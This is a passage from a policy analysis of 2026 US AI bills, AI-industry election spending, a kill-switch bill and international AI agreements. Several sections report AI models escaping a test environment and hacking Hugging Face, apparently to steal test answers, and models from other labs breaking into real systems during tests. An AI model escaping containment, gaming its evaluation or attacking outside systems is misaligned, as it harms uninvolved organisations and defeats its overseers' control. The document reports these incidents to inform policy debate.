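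Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party. The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same line as in the state laws. It also sorts their developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- **Large developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do.
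- **Very large developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. Outside organizations with a government licence would also assess whether their precautions were good enough.

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about a model that might speed up cancer research but has a 1% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people. An under secretary of commerce would license the assessors and could revoke their licences. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so each administration could choose someone who shared its view of the danger.

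The bill could also become outdated quickly. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations, and developers would have at least a year to publish their first plans. Models may be several times as capable by then. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

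### Counting sponsors

The table shows how many Republicans and Democrats sponsored some of the main AI bills and how far each bill had progressed. It counts all original sponsors for the bills introduced in July 2026, but only lead sponsors for the others.

| Bill | Subject | Rep. | Dem. | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual images | 2 | 0 | Law, May 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Testing advanced AI | 1 | 1 | Introduced, Sept. 2025 |
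| DEFIANCE Act | Lawsuits over sexual deepfakes | 0 | 2 | Passed Senate, Jan. 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Children online, including chatbots | 1 | 0 | Passed House, June 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Testing before release | 0 | 1 | Introduced, July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Oversight of frontier models | 3 | 3 | In committee, July 2026 |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Companies sharing information about AI risks | 7 | 4 | Introduced, July 2026 |

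The bills sponsored most evenly by both parties didn't get the furthest. A Republican Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act even though both of its lead sponsors were Democrats. All three bills that passed at least one chamber deal with sexual images or children, which suggests that a bill's subject mattered more than its sponsors. Gradual progress produces many harms of this kind, with identifiable victims, and Congress can apparently respond to them, though it has been much slower to act on possible catastrophes.

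A larger count gives a similar result. Steptoe's section on civil liberties and consumer protection lists 27 bills, counting two versions of one bill separately. Eight have lead sponsors from both parties, eight have only Republicans and eleven have only Democrats. Sponsorship varies sharply by subject. Four of the five bills about fraud, scams or robocalls have lead sponsors from both parties, while all four about AI in elections have only Democrats. AI safety has a good chance of staying bipartisan if legislators come to see it as similar to fraud, but a much lower chance if they begin to associate it with elections.

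But a legislator risks very little by sponsoring a bill. A Republican can sponsor a strict testing law to please worried voters and rely on party leaders never to hold a vote. Six sponsors are a good sign that a compromise exists, but the House has 435 members. In early September, LegiScan's record for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed only that the bill had been sent to two committees.

### Eleven bills without a House vote

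House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Party conflict doesn't seem to be the only reason. The Ways and Means Committee, for example, approved the AI Tax Integrity Act by 40 votes to 0 in July.

The House did pass bills on related subjects. In July it voted 216 to 212 for a $1.15 trillion defence bill that includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, though a close vote on so large a bill is almost no evidence of members' views on AI. In September it passed a bill on who pays for the electricity that data centres use. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called an electricity measure "relatively toothless" and the only AI action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

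Pressure on Congress to act on AI had grown. In July an OpenAI agent had broken into outside companies' systems during a test, and IAPP reported that on 9 September OpenAI urged congressional offices to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick path to a law. Two days later the House had gone home and wouldn't return until after the elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026).

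In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, had a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of these proposals was expected to advance. Cruz, who had promoted deregulation a year earlier, was now negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. At the end of September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he wanted to go ahead but he and Klobuchar didn't yet agree on a text, so a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January.

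That month also brought the clearest partisan signal so far. Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and blamed Democrats for rising concern about data centres and AI risk, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, but a single objection is normally enough to do that, so the blocks don't show how most Republicans would have voted. Trump also gave Republicans mixed signals. Ten days after promising not to hinder the industry "in any way", he signed a voluntary accord in which leading AI companies agreed to outside audits.

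The approaching elections were another reason to delay. IAPP reported that Democrats had little influence as the minority and were preparing their own approach to AI in case they regained power. As an invented example, if they valued a compromise at 6 points, their preferred law at 10 and no law at 0, waiting would make sense only with more than a 60% chance of passing their own law later. If campaigning on the issue were worth another 2 points, the threshold would fall to 40%. Two parties that agree about the danger can still fail to pass a law if either expects a better deal after the next election. In a long takeoff, this could happen before every congressional election.

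### AI companies on both sides

As AI spreads, more people gain or lose enough from it to organize politically. Investors have large sums at stake in keeping regulation light, while people who live near data centres worry about noise and electricity bills. These groups barely existed when states passed their first AI laws in 2019, and they don't divide neatly by party.

The AI industry is split over regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it directly to candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that it had raised more than $100 million by that month. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman,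 OpenAI's president, was another major donor. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so both evidently think they can win support in either party.

The AI super PACs' most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't have a clear choice for or against it. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, AI committees spent $79 million in total on 68 House and Senate seats, which means more than a quarter of the money went to this primary.

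*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI committees were changing tactics by October in response to a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

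Reports of the AI industry's election losses are often hard to interpret because they combine AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates with crypto or AI backing had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. But crypto committees spent $170 million of the combined $250 million, including $64 million on a failed attempt to keep Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

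Win rates can mislead in the other direction. Fairshake, the main crypto network, said it had backed winners in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 contests where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An AI committee can also build an impressive record by backing favourites. Neither measure counts the legislators who avoided sponsoring a safety bill because they feared an expensive campaign against them, and this deterrence may be the money's main effect.

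### Anthropic and the administration

Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration could have turned AI safety into a test of loyalty to the president. *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after months of negotiation over the company's limits on military use of its models. Because Anthropic funds the network that campaigns for stronger safeguards, Republicans who supported those safeguards risked appearing to side with a company the president had punished.

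In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and his administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to a new model. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called this an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight". The government lifted the controls around the end of the month. By July it was considering an independent regulator for AI models, and in September Anthropic joined other companies in signing a voluntary accord with Trump.

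Gradual progress gave the White House time to learn that frontier models can threaten national security and to restrict them, but also to reverse itself repeatedly. The reversals made it hard for companies and voters to tell what the Republican position was, which may be one reason the party hasn't united against safety rules. But improvised decisions are a poor substitute for a law because companies can't plan around them.

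Anthropic's proposals don't fit a simple contest between safety and industry either. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating to legislators. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that are easier for it to meet, so legislators would be unwise to treat Anthropic's position as the limit of what safety requires.

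### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

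These ballot results are the strongest evidence so far that ordinary voters will act on their dislike of something related to AI. They are much weaker evidence that voters want safety tests for frontier models, since someone can vote against a data centre because of the water it uses and have no opinion on whether AI might escape human control. The measures also appeared only where people had already organized to put them on the ballot, so opposition may be weaker elsewhere.

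Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, have tied data centres to AI safety by proposing a halt to data centre construction until Congress passes laws that include federal safety review of AI products before release. The proposal could turn popular local opposition to data centres into pressure for frontier regulation, but it also gives Republicans who oppose the halt a reason to oppose safety review. It has no Republican lead sponsor, although many Republican voters dislike data centres too. A separate safety bill would probably be easier to keep bipartisan.

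### What the elections changed

Democrats won control of Congress in November, helped by anger over data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). How much difference AI made is unclear. Democrats were already well ahead in the polls, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the pro-safety network. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI regulation, the two networks' candidates should have fared differently from each other. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and politicians may act on that interpretation whether or not it is correct.

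A legislator who was afraid to support the FRONTIER Act in July because of the AI industry's money has less reason to be afraid now. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But the companies can easily afford to refill their political committees before 2028.

By early December, the elections had changed who would run Congress, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Any bill it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 expires, including the FRONTIER Act and the eleven bills that were waiting for a House vote in September. Sponsors can introduce them again, but committees have to start over. Congress will have had less than six months to pass the FRONTIER Act, and the House was away campaigning for more than six weeks of that. Some sponsors are also leaving, including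 Jon Husted, the Republican who lost to Sherrod Brown in Ohio. In July, he and a Democrat introduced a bill to protect children from companion chatbots.

The lame-duck session gives Republicans a reason to compromise, because they will have less say over preemption once Democrats take charge. Democrats have less reason to hurry, since they can bring their own bills to a vote in January. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, who will remain president until January 2029, can veto whatever Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats can therefore pass AI bills through the House on their own but still need Republican help to make them law.

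The new majority will make it easier to tell why so little passed before. If bills stalled because Republican leaders didn't make time for them, one like the FRONTIER Act should reach the House floor in 2027 and attract a good number of Republican votes. If the main obstacle was disagreement over preemption, Democratic leaders will face it too, since their party includes both Trahan, who has offered to suspend state laws for three years, and the state legislators who wrote those laws. And if the parties have begun to divide over AI safety, Republicans who sponsored bills in 2026 will start to withdraw their support once a Democratic Congress takes them up.

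## What a visible AI accident did to opinion and legislation

People who expect gradual progress to help governance count on warning shots, visible AI failures that do limited harm and show that a worse one is possible. One came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its most advanced models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly confirmed case of AI models attacking an uninvolved organization from start to finish on their own.

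| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | The models begin trying to leave the test environment |
| 11–13 July | They attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 13 July | Date stamp on a draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports an attack by an autonomous AI system, without knowing whose |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
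| 23 July | Two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |

The accident almost certainly didn't inspire the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced two days after the disclosure. The draft on Lieu's website dates from three days before Hugging Face told the public anything. That draft names only Lieu, so the accident may have helped to recruit Moran, although sponsors often add names just before they introduce a bill. Moran was already interested in the subject. He had introduced a bill in late June to make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

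### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offering them earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would also have to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

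After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the department could order a company to slow or shut down a system that had caused such an incident. Incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, and an AI's attempts to resist shutdown or hide its actions from a monitor. A company could appeal, but asking the department to reconsider wouldn't suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which makes the bill less likely to become outdated than the FRONTIER Act.

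The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presented the bill as a remedy for the problems behind the Hugging Face accident, but the bill might not have applied to that accident. Under the bill, incidents count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that this one began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the models had left the controlled environment, but a safety law shouldn't depend on winning that argument. Covino and colleagues think the accident was also too small to trigger the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois.

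A kill switch would have helped little in July anyway, because OpenAI didn't find evidence of the escape until about five days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, but it may have a better chance if he reintroduces it in the new Congress. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so from January he will help set the new majority's agenda.

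### A warning and a real case

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script covered familiar complaints about AI, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then the possibility of catastrophe, and finally six policies, including a kill switch and government testing.

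According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and what had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed believable to both groups. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, though they preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

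Both rounds took place after OpenAI's disclosure, and most participants hadn't heard of the accident before their session. The tests therefore compare hearing a warning with hearing about a real case, and can't show how the accident itself changed public opinion.

The focus groups are weak evidence even as a comparison of messages. They are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their average scores. The firm didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade. The second script also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, argued that AI is dehumanizing, and admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The dials recorded immediate reactions, which may not last. The effects of the AI speeches that Battiston and colleagues tested had faded within about two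 months.

Still, the result is plausible. A warning from Altman persuades only people who trust him, and most Americans don't know who he is. It takes less trust to believe in a break-in that both companies have confirmed. In the first round, participants also supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A month before the accident, the AI Policy Institute had found overwhelming support in both parties for a guaranteed off switch. An accident could hardly raise such high support much, though it might make people care more about the issue.

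### When an event leads to a law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly pushes a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland defines it as an event that is sudden and uncommon, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to manage the news first.

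An event is rarely enough by itself to change policy. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that policy changes when three things coincide: a problem that people recognize, a proposal that is ready to use, and a favourable political mood. Together they open a "policy window", which usually closes quickly.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a good example. Congress had argued for years about a law on oil spills, partly over whether it should override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and television viewers saw seabirds covered in oil. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the states free to set tougher rules.

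The Hugging Face accident was just as sudden, and it suggested that much worse could happen. But its main victim was a technology company, and there was nothing to photograph. The public learned about it in stages, because two companies chose to disclose it. Unlike with a tanker running aground, an AI company may be the only one that knows its model has escaped. Gradual progress can therefore produce warning incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. This is a good argument for passing incident-reporting rules early, so that later warnings become public.

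In Kingdon's terms, the accident made the problem easier to recognize and Lieu already had a proposal, but the political mood did not favor action. Congress was about to break for an election campaign, and its members still disagreed about whether to override state laws. In mid-September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut".

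It is too early to say that the warning failed, because less than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure and the oil spill took 17 months to produce a law. But if even a successful warning takes that long to produce a law, it would be nearly useless in a six-month takeoff, though still useful in one that lasts several years.

### Loss of control, bad security or hype

Some AI security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Many of them thought the accident showed that developers can lose control of their models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, stressed that no human had directed or intended the attack. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, renewed its call for an international ban on developing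 it.

Many security professionals blamed OpenAI more than its models. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". J.B. Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen similarly argued in Branch (2026), *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, that it was a foreseeable failure of corporate governance, because OpenAI had chosen to build the models, test them in this way and leave safeguards off.

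The law professor Kate Klonick agreed that OpenAI had been careless. But she argues in Klonick (2026), *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, that the company's apology doubled as an advertisement, because it described models so capable that they had hacked a real company by accident. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time. Klonick doesn't suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. She worries that hype will lead Congress to choose a kill switch, which addresses an overpowering machine, when the actual problem was a company that cut corners. The wrong rule may then be hard to get rid of, as cookie notices have been.

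The first two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI weakened its safeguards and the models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Klonick's account that someone left the door open is incomplete, because according to Covino and colleagues the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI gained some publicity from describing the incident, but that doesn't make its description false.

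How people explain the accident affects which laws they have reason to support. A ban on superintelligence makes sense only if loss of control is a serious danger. Klonick recommends incident reporting, outside audits of test environments and liability for harm to other companies, which even someone who blames the accident entirely on sloppy engineering could support. People who interpret the accident differently can probably agree on these measures more easily than on a ban.

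### Did the parties take different sides?

The split over what the accident meant didn't follow party lines at first. Lieu said powerful AI systems "can go rogue", and his bill had a Republican co-sponsor. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, described OpenAI's model as "escaping containment". John Kennedy, a Republican senator, warned that a self-improving AI might slip out of human control.

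The most visible clash was between two Republicans. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Kennedy's bill would let the companies control the switch, so even he, the more worried of the two, didn't want to give the government the power that Lieu's bill would.

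Two weeks later a similar objection did cross party lines, when Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Some conservative media had also turned against kill switches. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026) sided with Paul, and the Washington Examiner ran an opinion piece titled *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

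The explanations could still become partisan. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to win rules that would hurt its smaller rivals, so Republicans who oppose regulation can easily dismiss an accident as hype. Trump gave his supporters a cue to do so when he called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September. Democrats who distrust large companies may prefer to blame corporate negligence.

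### More incidents, and more attention

OpenAI's accident was soon one of several. On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu cited continuing hacks by AI agents as a reason to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill quickly (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It also faults the models for discounting evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, so both the company and its AI were at fault, as in OpenAI's accident. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The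 Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

With four developers involved, politicians can't easily treat the problem as one company's mistake. But each new case is less surprising than the last, and people may come to see such break-ins as a normal consequence of AI, just as they got used to unusual weather.

There was little sign of this by autumn. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which half of American adults wanted to pause AI development. AI also became a higher priority for the public in Navigator Research's polls, but most of the rise since December 2025 came after August 2026. If the Hugging Face accident had been the main cause, the rise would probably have come sooner. The later incidents, the election campaign and anger over data centres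 may all have contributed more.

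## International agreements on AI since 2023

A safety law in one country does little about a dangerous model developed in another, so governments that want to control frontier AI eventually have to cooperate. They have been trying since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Some of their promises have since become more specific, but the most specific have few signatories, which include neither the United States nor China.

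### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The signatories promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. But they also accepted that their approaches might differ, so the declaration didn't commit them to any particular rule.

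In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety plans defining what level of risk was intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own limit and decided for itself whether it had stayed within it.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, paid less attention to catastrophic risks. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a promising industry, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The United States had signed the Bletchley declaration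 under Joe Biden, and Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so the change of president explains the American refusal better than the fifteen months of AI progress between the two summits.

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a smaller meeting that produced the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment would cover unreleased models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories commit to common methods for evaluating frontier models.

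Other parts of the Paris Call are weaker. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, which adds little in a country that has none. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing reports of serious incidents. The companies in Seoul had promised to stop at a particular level of risk, but the Paris Call contains no such promise.

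Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China hadn't signed the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration was too weak. Canada named six countries and ten companies as supporters, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the companies. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference between the lists.

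| Statement | Who signed | US | China | Main promise or request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov. 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study shared risks and keep meeting |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Companies only | One company | Set risk limits and stop if a model can't stay within them |
| Paris summit statement, Feb. 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Broad aims, such as wider access to AI |
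| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, Sept. 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission's president | No | No | Mandatory testing before release |
| Paris Call, Nov. 2026 | 6 to 9 countries, 9 or 10 companies | Companies only | No | Shutdown mechanisms, common evaluation methods |

None of these statements carries a penalty. (A Council of Europe treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 does bind the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and says little about frontier models.)

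The drop in signatories shown in the table may reflect more demanding terms rather than less cooperation. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a vague statement, so a more demanding one should attract fewer signatures at any time. The Bletchley Declaration might also have had fewer than 28 signatories if it had required shutdown mechanisms. American state laws are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the bills that lost Republican votes were also the stricter ones.

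### A framework within a year

The incidents of summer 2026 drew a quick international response. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries that joined the appeal.

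Two days later, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed a high-level UN Security Council meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and Bengio wanted a shared definition of an AI incident. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

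On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He told the Security Council the next day that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Common baselines could help a great deal if governments could learn from them where the danger begins, just as knowing the threshold helped groups in the laboratory games.

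Guterres can build on a new UN scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence and a new UN Global Dialogue in which every country can take part. But he can't require anyone to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution. Other countries could write a treaty without them, but it wouldn't bind the two governments with the most influence over frontier AI.

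### Europe's early law and its delay

The European Union has gone much further than any summit with its AI Act, which binds 27 countries and applies to foreign companies that sell AI there. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it hadn't anticipated technology like ChatGPT, but the law was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared. Governments and the European Parliament could therefore add a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, before the final law was published in July 2024.

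Carrying out the law proved harder. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. The first standard took almost three and a half years, longer than Davidson's middle estimate for an entire takeoff.

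In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament approved the final version of the proposal on 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June, less than five weeks before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
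| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI tools that create sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

In the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna said the changes would make Europe more competitive and give companies greater legal certainty. The new regulation also cites the missing standards as a reason for the changes. Right-wing groups and the liberal Renew group thought the changes did too little to reduce the burden on companies. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the law and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen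 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time, without fixing a law that overregulates.

European politicians therefore divide over AI rules, roughly along left–right lines. In March, Parliament backed its negotiating position on the delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Support fell to 423 votes to 57 in the final vote, with 174 abstentions, but a large majority still backed the compromise, which kept the law in force. In a parliament with many groups, parties that disagree can abstain or bargain over details, whereas a determined minority in the US Senate can stop most bills.

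The delay is also poor evidence about Europe's willingness to regulate the most dangerous models, because it left the rules for general-purpose models in place. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The weakness is again in the technical detail, since by October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet asked for formal standards for these models and was relying on a code of practice.

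### Does the American party gap appear elsewhere?

In the broadest comparison so far, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

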